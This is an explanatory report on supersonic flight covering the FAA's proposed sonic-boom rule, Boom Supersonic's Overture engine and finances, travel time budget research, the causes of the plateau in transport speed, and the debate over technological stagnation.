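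The proposal would replace the speed limit with a limit on the boom. The National Law Review explains that an airline could fly supersonically over land if it showed that the pressure jump at the surface would be at most 0.11 pounds per square foot, about one-eighteenth of Concorde's. The airline could choose how to show this, such as by measurement or modelling, and would not need permission for each flight once the FAA had approved its method. The limit would also cover secondary booms, which travel upwards until the upper atmosphere bends them back to the ground.

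The FAA based the figure on a NASA study of Mach cutoff and a government study of Concorde-era secondary booms in New England. The rule suits Mach cutoff much better than shaping. A thump can sound soft because its pressure rises slowly, even when the peak is fairly high. Engineers have typically predicted peaks of around 0.3 pounds per square foot or more for shaped designs, nearly three times the proposed limit. If the X-59's thump is similar, an airliner based on it would need a different rule. The FAA calls its limit an interim standard, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets common aviation rules, does not expect to agree on its own standard before 2031.

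The public had until 17 August 2026 to comment. In November, AVweb's *Texas, New Mexico Spaceports Propose 250-Mile Supersonic Flight Corridor* was still describing the rule as a proposal. (The company that hopes to fly first in that corridor, a planned test range, would use F-104s, the Mach 2 fighters of 1958.)

The FAA also has to write a rule for noise at take-off and landing. That rule may be harder for designers to meet, because quiet engines have wide fans, which add a lot of drag at supersonic speed. The executive order sets a June 2027 deadline for final noise standards.

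Congress may turn some of this into law. The House passed the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act by voice vote on 24 March 2026, and a Senate committee approved its own version on 22 July, according to the National Law Review. The House bill would give the FAA one year to lift the ban and until 1 April 2027 to set a noise standard. A law would be harder for a later president to reverse than an executive order, but it could not lift the bans that many other countries have on supersonic flight over their territory.

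### Overture's orders and engine

Boom Supersonic is the only company close to offering airlines a supersonic aircraft again. Its *Boom Fact Sheet* (2025) describes Overture as an airliner for 60 to 80 passengers with a cruising speed of Mach 1.7 and a range of 7,871 km. The company gives its order book as 130 aircraft, a little more than the 2707 had, but none of these is an unconditional order. United and American have agreed to buy 35 if the aircraft meets their conditions, and the other 95 are options, including all 20 for Japan Airlines. The airlines have paid non-refundable deposits of undisclosed size, according to UA.News' *United Airlines CEO doubts Overture will be ready in 2029*.

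The engine has been Boom Supersonic's biggest difficulty. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022, and General Electric, Safran and Pratt & Whitney declined to replace it, so Boom Supersonic is developing its own engine, called Symphony. On 21 November 2026 it briefly ran a prototype of the engine's core, the part that compresses the air and burns the fuel, for the first time. Founder Blake Scholl said the company had put the chance of success below 50%, and that the core worked on the second try. Boom Supersonic plans to test a complete engine in the middle of 2027. It must then certify the engine and build, fly and certify the aircraft.

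Overture was officially due to carry its first passengers in 2029. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said in October 2026 that it would not meet that date, and Scholl then conceded that it might be a year or two late. Even that looks optimistic, since none has been built. The company finished an assembly plant in North Carolina in 2024, with more than $50 million of public money, and UA.News reports that the plant has been mostly idle. In March, Kirby put the chance that the aircraft would ever enter service at 50%.

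Boom is also short of money. Scholl has said that Overture could cost more than $8 billion to develop, according to Contrary Research, and the company had raised nearly $1 billion by the end of 2025. It plans to earn the rest by selling Superpower, a 42-megawatt gas turbine with the same core as Overture's engine, to AI data centres. Aerospace America reported Scholl as saying that the profits would pay for the airliner and that the company had all the money it needed. But PaxEx.Aero questioned whether Crusoe, the first customer, could afford the 29 turbines it had ordered for $1.25 billion. Crusoe's deal collapsed in September 2026. Scholl says other customers will take about 250 megawatts, or six turbines, in 2027.

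Crusoe would have paid about $43 million for each turbine. If Boom Supersonic kept a fifth of that as profit, it would have to sell around 800 turbines to earn the missing $7 billion. Boom Supersonic (2026) expects to make 50 a year by 2029, and making 800 at that rate would take 16 years. A higher profit margin or new investors could make this much shorter, but the turbine business would have to succeed on a large scale before it could pay for an airliner.

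### Could it make money?

The best argument for Overture is that it would be easier to sell than Concorde was. It is smaller, so an airline would have fewer expensive seats to fill. At Mach 1.7 it would run cooler, and its engines are meant to work without afterburners. Airlines also sell far more business-class seats than they did in 1976. Boom Supersonic promises fares similar to today's business class and claims in its fact sheet that airlines could profit on more than 600 routes.

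Independent estimates are less encouraging. Quartz reports that an airliner like Overture would probably use five to seven times as much fuel per passenger-kilometre as a subsonic one, the same range that the International Council on Clean Transportation, an environmental research group, published in 2018. The council's best case was three times the fuel used per subsonic business-class passenger, who takes up more room than an economy passenger. Its worst case was nine times the fuel used per economy passenger. The business-class comparison is fairer for an aircraft with only premium seats.

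A rough calculation suggests that the cost of ordinary jet fuel would not by itself rule out business-class fares. An average passenger between New York and London uses about 45 gallons each way. A supersonic flight using five to seven times as much would need $1,100 to $1,600 of fuel per passenger for a return trip, at $2.50 a gallon, while business-class tickets often cost several thousand dollars. But Scholl has told Congress that sustainable aviation fuel, made from waste, plants or captured carbon, is key to Overture's environmental case. That fuel typically costs two to four times as much as ordinary fuel, which would raise the bill to between $2,200 and $6,300.

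The development cost per aircraft depends on how many Boom Supersonic sells. Spread over 130 Overtures, $8 billion is about $62 million each, which an airline could probably bear on an aircraft with a quoted price of $200 million. If Boom sold only 14, the number of Concordes that went into airline service, the cost would be about $570 million each. British Airways could run Concorde at a profit because taxpayers had absorbed this cost, but Boom's investors will want to recover it.

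The number of suitable routes is also uncertain. In 2023 NASA reported that studies it had commissioned found potential markets on about 50 routes, far fewer than Boom Supersonic's 600. The figures are not strictly comparable, because NASA was considering aircraft for Mach 2 to Mach 4 and mostly flights over oceans. But Overture's range is also too short for some of the long routes where speed would be worth most. It would have to stop for fuel between San Francisco and Tokyo, for example, which are over 8,200 km apart. Under the proposed rule it could use only Mach cutoff over land, so passengers would be paying for a Mach 1.7 aircraft but flying at about Mach 1.15.

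## Does a fixed travel time budget limit the value of speed?

Boom Supersonic hopes that passengers will pay extra to save a few hours. Research on everyday travel suggests that when travel gets faster, people go farther and spend about as much time traveling as before. Researchers call this roughly constant amount of time, about an hour a day, the *travel time budget*.

### An hour a day

Yacov Zahavi, who studied household travel surveys for the World Bank, did the most to make the idea known. In *Equilibrium between travel demand system supply and urban structure* (1977), he put the budget at about 1.1 hours a day per traveller, door to door. He compared surveys taken more than a decade apart in Washington and in the Twin Cities (Minneapolis and Saint Paul). The table gives his figures for car travellers.

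| City and year | Speed (km/h) | Distance per day (km) | Trips per day | Hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1955 | 18.8 | 20.5 | 3.1 | 1.09 |
| Washington, 1968 | 23.3 | 25.9 | 3.2 | 1.11 |
| Twin Cities, 1958 | 21.5 | 24.5 | 3.6 | 1.14 |
| Twin Cities, 1970 | 28.5 | 32.3 | 3.8 | 1.13 |

In the Twin Cities, speed rose by 33% and distance by 32%, mostly because people made longer trips. Public transport users fit the rule less well. In Washington, their daily travel time rose from 1.27 to 1.42 hours. Zahavi attributed this to speeds so low that even two trips took longer than the budget, but travel time also rose by about 10% for users in the Twin Cities, where public transport was slightly faster.

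Zahavi found a similar regularity in travel spending. Households that made all their trips by car spent about 10.5% of their income on travel, whatever that income was. Marchetti's *Anthropological Invariants in Travel Behavior* (1994) gives 13% of disposable income. The share is much less constant among people without cars. Schäfer's *Long-Term Trends in Global Passenger Mobility* (2007) reports 3–5% for households that rely on walking, cycling and public transport, and 10–15% for those with a motor vehicle.

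If people spend a fixed share of a growing income on travel, they travel farther, and if they have only an hour a day to do it, they must switch to faster vehicles. *The future mobility of the world population* (Schafer and Victor, 2000) used these two budgets to project travel in eleven world regions up to 2050.

Marchetti, a physicist by training, thought people travel for about an hour a day by instinct, because they want as large a territory as possible but limit the time they spend exposed to danger outside their "cave". Someone who walks at 5 km/h for an hour, including the return trip, can get 2.5 km from home, which gives a territory of about 20 km². He found that the territories of Greek villages averaged 22 km², and that Berlin's radius grew from 2.5 km in 1800 to about 20 km in the age of the car. He also noted that prisoners walk for an hour a day, which prison rules explain more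 simply.

### How much time can a faster aircraft save?

Platt argued in 1965 that faster travel was losing its value because jets had already removed most of the delay. New York and London are about 5,570 km apart. The table assumes four hours on the ground for getting to and from the airport, checking in and so on, and ignores the time an aircraft needs to speed up and slow down.

| Cruising speed (km/h) | Hours in the air | Hours door to door | Saving over the row above (hours) |
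|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 6.2 | 10.2 | |
| 1,800 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| 5,400 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| Infinite | 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

An aircraft six times as fast would only halve the journey time. In general, a trip of distance d at speed v with g hours on the ground takes

T = g + d/v,

so a small increase in speed saves time in proportion to d/v². An extra 100 km/h saves 37 minutes at 900 km/h, ten minutes at 1,800 and about one minute at 5,400. Cutting an hour from the time on the ground would save as much as raising the cruising speed from 900 to 1,073 km/h, which is just above the speed of sound at cruising height. By contrast, the first jets saved around four days compared with an ocean liner.

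Higher speeds save more time on longer trips. Over 16,000 km, doubling the speed from 900 km/h saves nearly nine hours. Savings can also matter more when they cross a threshold, such as making a same-day return practical. *Toward Green Mobility* (Ausubel, Marchetti and Meyer, 1998) says that about 60% of air trips in Europe were by business travellers who went home the same day. A very determined person could do this between New York and London if the trip took five hours each way, but at seven hours it would hardly be practical.

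Their best example of a threshold comes from Hong Kong, where ferries across the harbour took about an hour and carried 300,000 people a day. After tunnels cut the crossing to five to ten minutes, traffic rose to two million a day. Hong Kong also grew and became richer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of speed, but few would doubt that the shorter crossing created a lot of new travel.

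### Turning speed into distance

Marchetti and Ausubel drew almost the opposite conclusion to Platt's. In their view, if people keep travelling for an hour a day, they can always use more speed to go farther.

A simple model reconciles the two views without an instinct. Suppose that every doubling of the distance people can cover is worth the same to them, so that they gain a·ln(d) from distance d, and that each hour of travel costs them w in lost time. If they travel for t hours at speed v, the net benefit is

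a·ln(vt) − wt.

This is greatest when t = a/w, which doesn't depend on speed, so people would use all extra speed to travel farther. But each doubling of speed would add the same benefit, a·ln 2, so going from 900 to 1,800 km/h would be worth no more than going from 450 to 900, although it costs far more. If each doubling of distance were worth less than the one before, people would travel for less time as speeds rose, as Platt's argument implies.

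Cost matters in Zahavi's own equation too. If M is the money and T the time that a household spends on travel, and c is the cost per kilometre, then

M/T = v × c.

For American city driving in 1967–68, he estimated that c fell in proportion to v^0.75 as speed rose. Doubling the speed therefore raised the hourly cost of driving by only 19%, which drivers could afford as their incomes grew. Speed raises hourly costs much more for supersonic aircraft. Concorde was 2.4 times as fast as a Boeing 787 and burned nearly six times as much fuel per seat per kilometre, so it used about fourteen times as much per seat per hour. A traveller with a fixed money budget would have travelled much less far on Concorde, even with plenty of time left.

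### Average speed rose while top speed stood still

Average speed can rise without any vehicle getting faster. A person who drives for an hour a day at 40 km/h covers 40 km. If they spend five of those minutes on air travel instead, at the 260 km/h that Schäfer gives as the average door-to-door speed of flying, their daily average rises to 58 km, 46% more. Five minutes a day is about 30 hours a year, enough for a return trip to a place almost 4,000 km away.

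Much of the growth in travel since 1950 happened this way. Schäfer estimates that the average person in the world travelled 1,400 km by car, bus, train and aircraft in 1950 and 5,500 km in 2000. In North America, the daily average rose from 30 to 70 km. At 1.2 hours a day, North Americans' average speed would have risen from 25 to 58 km/h, although airliners flew no faster in 2000 than in 1960. But Schäfer has no data on travel time for 1950, so some of the increase in distance may have come from people spending more time travelling.

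Over longer periods, growth rates depend heavily on whether they include walking. *Dynamics of Transport and Energy Systems* (Grübler, Nakicenovic and Schafer, 1992) puts travel by vehicle in France at about 20 metres per person per day in 1800 and more than 35 km at the time of writing. That is a 1,750-fold increase, or about 4% a year. Ausubel and colleagues put walking before vehicles at 5 km a day. If French people also walked that far in 1800, total travel grew only about sevenfold, or 1% a year. Marchetti's figure of 3% a year for the growth in mean speed in France over two centuries is therefore much too high once walking is included.

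According to *Cars and Civilization* (Ausubel, 2014), cars have averaged 35–40 km/h in most countries since about 1920, so people could travel much faster on average only by flying more. Americans still spent only about a minute a day in the air.

Schäfer expected North Americans to travel 140 km a day by 2050. They would cover 56% of that distance by aircraft or fast train, in about twelve minutes a day, which is roughly 390 km/h door to door. Cruising speeds would not have to rise for this, but people would have to get through airports much faster or take longer flights. At 260 km/h, the aircraft and train travel would take 18 minutes a day.

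Other forecasters expected travel to level off. In *Evolution of Transport Systems*, Grübler and Nakićenović (1991) fitted S-curves and predicted that the world's car fleet and air traffic would both stop growing within 20 to 30 years, after the fleet had grown by another 20–40% and air traffic by 60–80%. These ceilings were too low, as ceilings from fitted S-curves often are. The car fleet has since more than doubled, and air traffic had roughly quadrupled by 2019.

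### The magnetic-levitation forecast

Ausubel and colleagues thought that the next increase in speed would come from maglevs, trains that hover above or between magnets. They dated the commercial steam locomotive to 1824, the petrol engine to 1886 and the jet to 1941, and concluded that a new fast form of transport was due in about 2000. That forecast relies on just two gaps, of 62 and 55 years, and on the same assumption as envelope curves, that a successor will always arrive. They also wanted a jumbo jet "soon" that could fly above Mach 5.

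In Marchetti's boldest version, a train would accelerate at half the acceleration of gravity for the first half of the trip and brake at the same rate for the second. A trip of distance d at acceleration a takes 2√(d/a), so the 1,900 km from Casablanca to Paris would take about 20 minutes, and a woman could work in Paris and be home in Casablanca to cook dinner. The train's top speed, √(da), which Marchetti doesn't mention, would be about 11,000 km/h, three times the SR-71's record.

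The train would run in a tube with some of the air pumped out. Ausubel and colleagues suggested the air pressure at a height of 15 km, but at that pressure a train at 11,000 km/h would be travelling at about Mach 9 and would face the same heating as a hypersonic aircraft, so the tube would have to contain far less air. They did recognise that power would be a problem. A 100-tonne train would need about 1.5 gigawatts just before the halfway point, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

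More modest maglevs have also spread very slowly. Ausubel and colleagues described a line from Hamburg to Berlin as already under construction, but the German government cancelled it in 2000. The only fast maglev in regular service is the 30 km line to Shanghai's airport, which now runs slower than China's fastest wheeled trains. Japan is building a 500 km/h line from Tokyo to Nagoya, but has dropped its 2027 opening date and expects to finish in the mid-2030s at the earliest. In 2014, Ausubel still thought maglevs were the most promising option and mentioned Elon Musk's Hyperloop, a similar train in a tube. Hyperloop One, the best-known company trying to build one, closed at the end of 2023.

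None of this shows that people had stopped wanting speed. A maglev needs new track, and one in a vacuum tube needs hundreds of kilometres of tunnel or sealed pipe before it can carry anyone. The builders would have to recover that cost from passengers who can already travel by plane or fast train.

### Is the hour really constant?

In *TTB or Not TTB, that is the Question* (2004), Mokhtarian and Chen reviewed more than two dozen studies and concluded that travel time is not constant "except, perhaps, at the most aggregate level". It varies with income, sex, employment, car ownership and the density of the area where people live. They also found no well-understood mechanism that would keep the average constant. Zahavi himself had written that the budget could differ widely between travellers and from day to day. By 1981, *The UMOT Model*, a progress report on his forecasting model, treated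 average travel time as a statistical relationship that changed with speed, not as a constraint.

Researchers have also used the same number for different averages. Zahavi's 1.1 hours is an average over people who travelled that day, while Schafer and Victor's 1.1 hours is an average over everyone. If a fifth of the population stays at home, 1.1 hours per traveller is 0.88 hours per person. Some surveys leave out walking, which Mokhtarian and Chen say made up 30–40% of travel time in Britain in the 1970s.

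Defenders reply that differences in survey methods explain many of the exceptions. Schafer, in *Regularities in Travel Demand*, compared about 30 surveys from more than ten countries and found what he called a "rather rough stability". In one of his tables, the unadjusted daily travel time per person is 0.92 hours in Britain and 1.21 in the Netherlands. Adjusting for children, unreported trips and the way interviewers asked their questions raises the British figure to 1.15 hours.

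This explains the gap well, but it also weakens the evidence for a constant travel time budget. If survey methods can change a result by 25%, a close match between two unadjusted surveys may be a coincidence. Ausubel and colleagues collected figures ranging from 52 minutes for Americans in 1994 to 109 for Californians in 1987–88. They suggested that the Californian figure was high partly because the survey left out young children and because Californians eat and bank in their cars. They gave the low American figure less scrutiny, although that survey also left out children.

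A stable average can also hide opposite trends. If commuting lengthens by ten minutes while shopping trips shorten by ten, the total stays the same even though a budget caused neither change. But a rough average may be enough for long-range forecasts. When Schäfer raised the budget in his North American projection from 1.2 to 1.5 hours, the projected share of travel by aircraft and fast train in 2050 fell from 55% to 44%, still three times the share in 2000.

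### Video meetings and remote work

Marchetti expected travel and communications to grow together, as they had in France since 1800, because people who travel more widely have more people to keep in touch with. Ausubel claimed in 2014 that working from home does not reduce travel, because people use the time they save for shopping and leisure trips.

The pandemic tested both ideas. Video meetings became routine in 2020 and air traffic fell by about two-thirds, but in 2024 traffic passed its 2019 level. Cheap video calls did not end the demand for long trips. But business travel recovered more slowly, and companies were still spending less on it in 2024 than in 2019, adjusted for inflation.

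Remote work fits the idea of a fixed travel time budget less well. Americans now work about a quarter of their paid days at home, up from around 7% in 2019. They spent roughly twelve fewer minutes a day travelling in 2021 than in 2019, though the pandemic was still keeping many people at home. Cevat Giray Aksoy and colleagues surveyed workers in 27 countries in 2021 and 2022 and found that each day worked from home saved an average of 72 minutes of commuting. Workers said they spent about 40% of that time on more work, 11% on caring for others, and about a third on leisure, which may have included some trips.

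These answers don't fit a fixed need to travel for an hour a day. A defender of the fixed budget could point out that some remote workers moved farther from their offices and now commute less often but for longer. They could also argue that a few unusual years can't overturn decades of surveys. The slow recovery of business travel is probably a bigger concern for supersonic airlines, because their best customers are people whose time is expensive, and a video meeting saves them the whole ten hours.

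## What ended the rise in speed, and does it show a wider technological slowdown?

Trains kept getting faster after airliners stopped. Ingenia reports that high-speed trains raised passenger rail speeds from about 100 km/h to 300–350 km/h in the half-century after 1950. In Japan and western Europe they competed with airlines on journeys of up to three or four hours. The plateau in air speeds therefore didn't happen simply because people stopped wanting to save time. A good explanation has to account for these trains as well as for Concorde.

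### Five possible causes

The table sets out what should have happened if each of the usual explanations had been the main one.

| Cause | Prediction | Case that fits | Case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Speed stops near a natural threshold, whoever pays | The human record, just below escape velocity | Concorde, which flew at Mach 2 for 27 years |
| Fuel cost | Vehicles slow down when fuel gets dearer and speed up when it gets cheaper | Fast container ships after 1973 | Airliners, which levelled off while oil was cheap |
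| Regulation | Speed keeps rising wherever no rule forbids it | Supersonic flight over the United States | Ocean routes, which stayed open to Concorde |
| Weak demand | Fast vehicles work, but few customers buy them | Concorde and the Sonic Cruiser | High-speed trains |
| End of Cold War spending | Speed stops rising when governments stop paying | Apollo | American military aircraft of the 1980s |

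Engineers could have exceeded most of the speeds at which the curves levelled off. Physics made some increases in speed much more expensive than others. Thresholds such as the steep rise in drag near Mach 1 therefore help explain where the curves levelled off, but people still had to decide that going faster wasn't worth the price.

The rise in fuel prices after the 1973 oil shock came too late to explain why airliners stopped getting faster. Their speeds had levelled off by about 1960, and they didn't increase when fuel became cheap again in the 1990s.

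Shipping provides an example of a slowdown caused by fuel costs. In 1972 the American company Sea-Land began running container ships that could do 33 knots (61 km/h). Water resistance rises at least with the square of speed, so a ship burns more than twice as much fuel per kilometre at 33 knots as at 22. After oil prices rose, the ships cost too much to run, and Sea-Land sold all eight to the US Navy in the early 1980s.

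Regulation can't explain why ordinary airliners stopped at Mach 0.85, since the American ban applies only above Mach 1. It doesn't explain Concorde's poor sales for ocean routes either. The Soviet Union had no such ban and Aeroflot didn't need to make a profit, yet it still gave up on the Tu-144. But the Tu-144 was a poor aircraft, so its failure tells us little about how a good one would have done there. Roads are a cleaner comparison, because on stretches of German motorway without a speed limit, cars average around 125 km/h, close to the legal limit in neighbouring countries, even though many cars could do 200.

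Government funding comes closest to explaining the speed record for crewed vehicles. From the X-1 onwards, every vehicle that raised the record belonged to a state programme, and Apollo's budget peaked three years before Apollo 10 flew. Without Apollo, the record might have stayed at a little over 28,000 km/h from 1961 until April 2026, when Artemis II would have raised it by about 40%. A chart of that history would show slow progress instead of no progress after 1970, even though the technology of 2026 would be no better.

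The spending explanation fits military aircraft less well. In the mid-1980s, American defence spending, adjusted for inflation, was back at around its Vietnam War peak. The Air Force could afford fast aircraft, but it put some of the money into subsonic stealth aircraft because it had found better ways than speed to survive enemy missiles.

### One cause or three?

The three rises in speed therefore ended for different reasons. Crewed spaceflight lost its funding around the time it met its goal, missiles made speed less useful to air forces, and airlines found that passengers wouldn't pay more to go faster. The rises ended within about ten years of each other, but they had only a little in common. Each further step cost more, and people already had most of the benefit, such as crossing an ocean in hours instead of days.

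This also explains why trains kept getting faster. Going from 100 to 300 km/h saves three hours and 20 minutes on a 500 km journey, slightly more than the time saved by doubling an airliner's speed between New York and London. Faster trains could still save passengers hours, and engineers could reach the necessary speeds with wheels and electric motors.

The role of the American supersonic ban is open to dispute. Airlines might have ordered more supersonic aircraft if they could have flown them between New York and Los Angeles. Repealing the ban would test this only if the new rule allowed flight well above Mach 1. The present proposal in practice favours speeds of about Mach 1.15, so a lack of orders under it would prove little. A better test would be a large country allowing Mach 1.7 over land. If airlines still bought almost no supersonic aircraft, the ban could not have been the main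 obstacle.

As launches get cheaper, private customers may start paying for trips round the Moon, which would mean that cost was holding them back. If they don't, there was probably never much demand for spaceflight beyond governments.

### Travel speed as evidence of stagnation

Several writers use the plateau in speed to argue that technological progress as a whole has slowed since about 1970. The investor Peter Thiel made this argument in *The End of the Future* (2011), writing that "We are no longer moving faster" and that centuries of acceleration had gone into reverse with Concorde's retirement in 2003. He repeats the point in The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel* (2026) and adds that airport security has made journeys slower than in the 1990s. But for almost everyone who didn't fly on Concorde, the acceleration had ended more than forty years before its retirement.

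Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, gives a more accurate date. In a 2012 paper, *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, he wrote that travel got faster until the Boeing 707 in 1958 and had not got faster since. In his book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues more broadly that many of the great improvements in living standards could happen only once. Travel in 1820 was "no faster than hoof or sail", as Prospect's *The end of economic growth* describes it, and the enormous gain from replacing the horse with the jet cannot be repeated.

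The economist Tyler Cowen relied less on speed in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). New Monetarism's *Cowen on Innovation* (2011) summarises him as saying that advances since 1962 are small compared with those between 1905 and 1962, such as the car and the aeroplane. In a comment on a review at Econlib (2011), Cowen called income statistics the single most important piece of evidence. According to Bayesian Investor, the median American family's income would have been 50% higher if it had kept growing at its 1945–1970 rate.

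### Exhausted opportunities or lost nerve?

Cowen and Gordon mainly blame exhausted opportunities. Cowen calls the easy gains "low-hanging fruit", and one of his examples is sending many more people to college, which a country can't keep repeating. According to a Cato Institute review, he also cites the economist Charles Jones, who found that 80% of American growth between 1950 and 1993 came from ideas that people had already discovered. The reviewer objects that nobody can know what future discoveries will bring.

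Others think the opportunities were there but society stopped pursuing them. Thiel calls the two explanations "nature" and "nurture" and leans towards nurture, by which he means risk aversion, bureaucracy and regulation. The New Atlantis' *Accelerating to Where?* quotes the writer James Pethokoukis, who lists supersonic aircraft among the things America made hard to build. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist and nanotechnology researcher, blames "cultural reaction and regulatory ossification" in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?*. Seliger (2020), in a review also titled *Where Is My Flying Car?*, prefers the simpler explanation that flying is difficult, uses a lot of energy and ends in catastrophe when it goes wrong.

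Ayres combines the two explanations. He says that gains in energy efficiency slowed because the easiest options had been used up, but also because institutions were rigid and rules protected established monopolies.

The timing counts against culture as an explanation for the plateau in speed. Thiel dates the turning point to the summer of 1969, when Woodstock followed the Moon landing by three weeks. By then airliner speeds had been flat for almost ten years, and the government had already cut back both the Mach 3 bomber and Apollo. Public opposition may well have tipped the close congressional votes that ended the Boeing 2707 in 1971, but Boeing would still have had to find buyers for it.

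The cultural explanation also overlaps with weak demand. An essay excerpted in *The Anti-Promethean Backlash* (2022), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, which Cowen co-writes, compares the abandonment of supersonic travel to Ming China's abandonment of its treasure fleet. The Niskanen Center attributes the change in attitudes to rising wealth, which led people to care less about material growth and more about their surroundings. If so, residents who objected to sonic booms were choosing quiet over speed because their wants had changed, which doesn't require any loss of ability or nerve.

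Hall also blames lawsuits for the collapse of small-aircraft manufacturing. American companies delivered nearly 18,000 small aircraft and business jets in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Congress limited manufacturers' liability for older aircraft that year, and deliveries recovered to a little over 3,000 by 2007. Lawsuits probably caused some of the collapse, but if they had caused most of it, deliveries would probably have recovered more. However, manufacturers remained liable for newer aircraft, which could explain the weak recovery.

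### Hall's argument about energy

Hall also makes a more specific argument, which is easier to check. On his blog, Where Is My Flying Car? (2021), he says that usable energy grew about 7% a year for some 300 years. He calls this the Henry Adams curve, after the American historian who wrote about it. He attributes 3% of the yearly growth to population, 2% to better efficiency and 2% to greater energy use per person.

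Energy use per person stopped growing in the 1970s. Shumwaysmith (2023) puts the plateau at about 10 kilowatts per American. Another fifty years of growth at 2% a year would have brought it to about 27 kilowatts.

Overcoming Bias' *Elois Ate Your Flying Car* quotes Hall's claim that most technological predictions in 1950s and 1960s science fiction assumed continued growth in energy. Hall argues that the writers were roughly right except about transport and space travel, which need a great deal of energy. Next Big Idea Club's *Where Is My Flying Car?* calls this contrast a "stark pattern", rather than the random hits and misses one might have expected.

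The long trend depends on leaving out firewood. Official figures that include it show Americans using about 3.4 kilowatts each in 1850 and just under 12 in 1973, growth of only 1% a year. Hall excludes wood because people burned it for heat and got no mechanical work from it. But much of the coal that replaced wood was burned for heat too. Adams's own numbers are also less reliable than they seem. He got his figure of 234 horsepower for 1835 by starting from the 30,000 horsepower of a steamship in 1905 and halving it every ten years. The *Great Western*, which first crossed the Atlantic in 1838, had about 750.

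Even if the trend is real, it ended too late to explain why airliner speeds stopped rising. Energy use per American rose by more than 40% between 1960 and 1973, while airliners got no faster.

Supersonic travel would also have needed far less than Hall's 27 kilowatts. American jet fuel consumption averages about 0.35 kilowatts per person. If all flights used six times as much fuel, roughly what Concorde used per seat compared with a Boeing 787, the increase would be about 1.75 kilowatts, or eight years of growth in energy use per person at 2% a year. The country could have supplied that energy, but passengers would have had to pay for the extra fuel.

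Thiel also linked speed to energy, arguing in 2011 that the high cost of fuel, the official explanation for slower travel, pointed to a much larger failure of energy innovation, including in nuclear power. France is a useful check on this argument because it built enough reactors to supply around 70% of its electricity. It has very fast trains, but its airlines fly the same Airbuses and Boeings as other airlines, and cheap nuclear electricity is of little direct use to aircraft that burn kerosene.

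### Productivity and research effort

The stagnation argument can be made from productivity figures, which cover the whole economy, without relying on travel speed. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) is what remains of output growth after economists subtract the contributions of extra labour and capital, and they often use it as a rough measure of technological progress.

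American labour productivity grew by 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 1.1% after that, according to a Fortune article quoted in *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (Currier, 2026). The 1.1% rate can't apply to the whole period since 1973, because growth recovered in the 1990s. The TFP figures in the table come from Gordon's 2016 book.

| Period | Measure | Growth per year | Source |
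|---|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | TFP | 1.9% | Gordon |
| 1948–1973 | Labour productivity | 2.9% | Currier |
| 1970–1994 | TFP | 0.6% | Gordon |
| 1975–1995 | Labour productivity | 1.4% | Ayres |
| 1994–2004 | TFP | 1.0% | Gordon |
| 1995–2000 | Labour productivity | 2.3% | Ayres |
| 2004–2014 | TFP | 0.4% | Gordon |

Over 25 years, output per hour doubles if it grows at 2.9% a year but rises by less than a third at 1.1%. The slowdown is large and appears in both measures.

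Productivity and travel speed didn't move together. Productivity grew quickly for thirteen years after airliners stopped getting faster, and it picked up in the 1990s without any change in their speed. Air transport also accounts for less than 1% of American output, so a plateau in airliner speed could have little direct effect on total output.

The best-known evidence for exhausted opportunities comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared progress with the effort behind it, using the equation

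growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher was producing about one-eighteenth as much growth. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth in total factor productivity had fallen. Research productivity had dropped by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

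The result depends partly on counting progress in percentages. A 35% improvement in a modern chip adds far more transistors than a 35% improvement in a chip from 1971, so by an absolute measure researchers have become more productive. Still, regulation doesn't easily explain the need for more and more chip researchers, because chip designers faced little of it. Chipmakers kept chips improving by greatly increasing the effort, which customers paid for, but nobody did the same for human speed after 1969.

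Thiel makes a cruder version of the argument. He says about 100 times as many people earn PhDs today as in the 1920s, so even if progress is as fast as it was then, the average scientist is 99% less productive. This counts everyone with a PhD as a working researcher, but many are not.

### Progress in other directions

The Adam Smith Institute's *Peter Thiel is wrong about technological advance here* argues that a product often becomes "good enough" in one respect and then improves in others, using cars as its example. New Monetarism describes a 1959 Oldsmobile whose radio and seat belts the dealer had to install. The car soon leaked oil, often needed new tyres and did not always start in cold weather. A modern car gets to work no faster but is much better in almost every other way. In air travel, the later improvements were in fares, range and safety.

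Ingenia found that most successful developments in transport since 1950 were incremental, while some radical ones, such as Concorde and the hovercraft, failed. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025) likewise argues that small advances add up, though it concedes that regulation and lawsuits have held back some kinds of innovation.

Cato's reviewer points to another kind of progress, the free entertainment and communication on the internet, which government statistics barely count. This is a fair objection to the productivity figures only if the statistics leave out more now than they used to. Gordon points out that earlier statistics also left out much of the value of clean water, electric light and the fall in infant deaths, and he argues that the uncounted gains before 1970 were larger than those since.

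Hall answers the computing objection by arguing that computation isn't valuable in itself. A modern computer can do 10,000 times as much as one from 1970 while running on a couple of small batteries. He thinks this has transformed the lives of computer specialists but has done little for waitresses and truck drivers, and may even have made their lives worse. That seems too harsh, given how much truck drivers use navigation and phones, but it is reasonable to ask who benefits.

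### What they think now that AI has advanced

In June 2025, Thiel told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he still broadly believed in stagnation (interview excerpted in New Savanna's *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless*, 2025). He compared AI to the internet of the late 1990s, which he thought had added perhaps one percentage point to annual growth for 10 to 15 years. He wasn't sure that would be enough to end the stagnation, and he found it unhealthy that AI was "the only thing we have".

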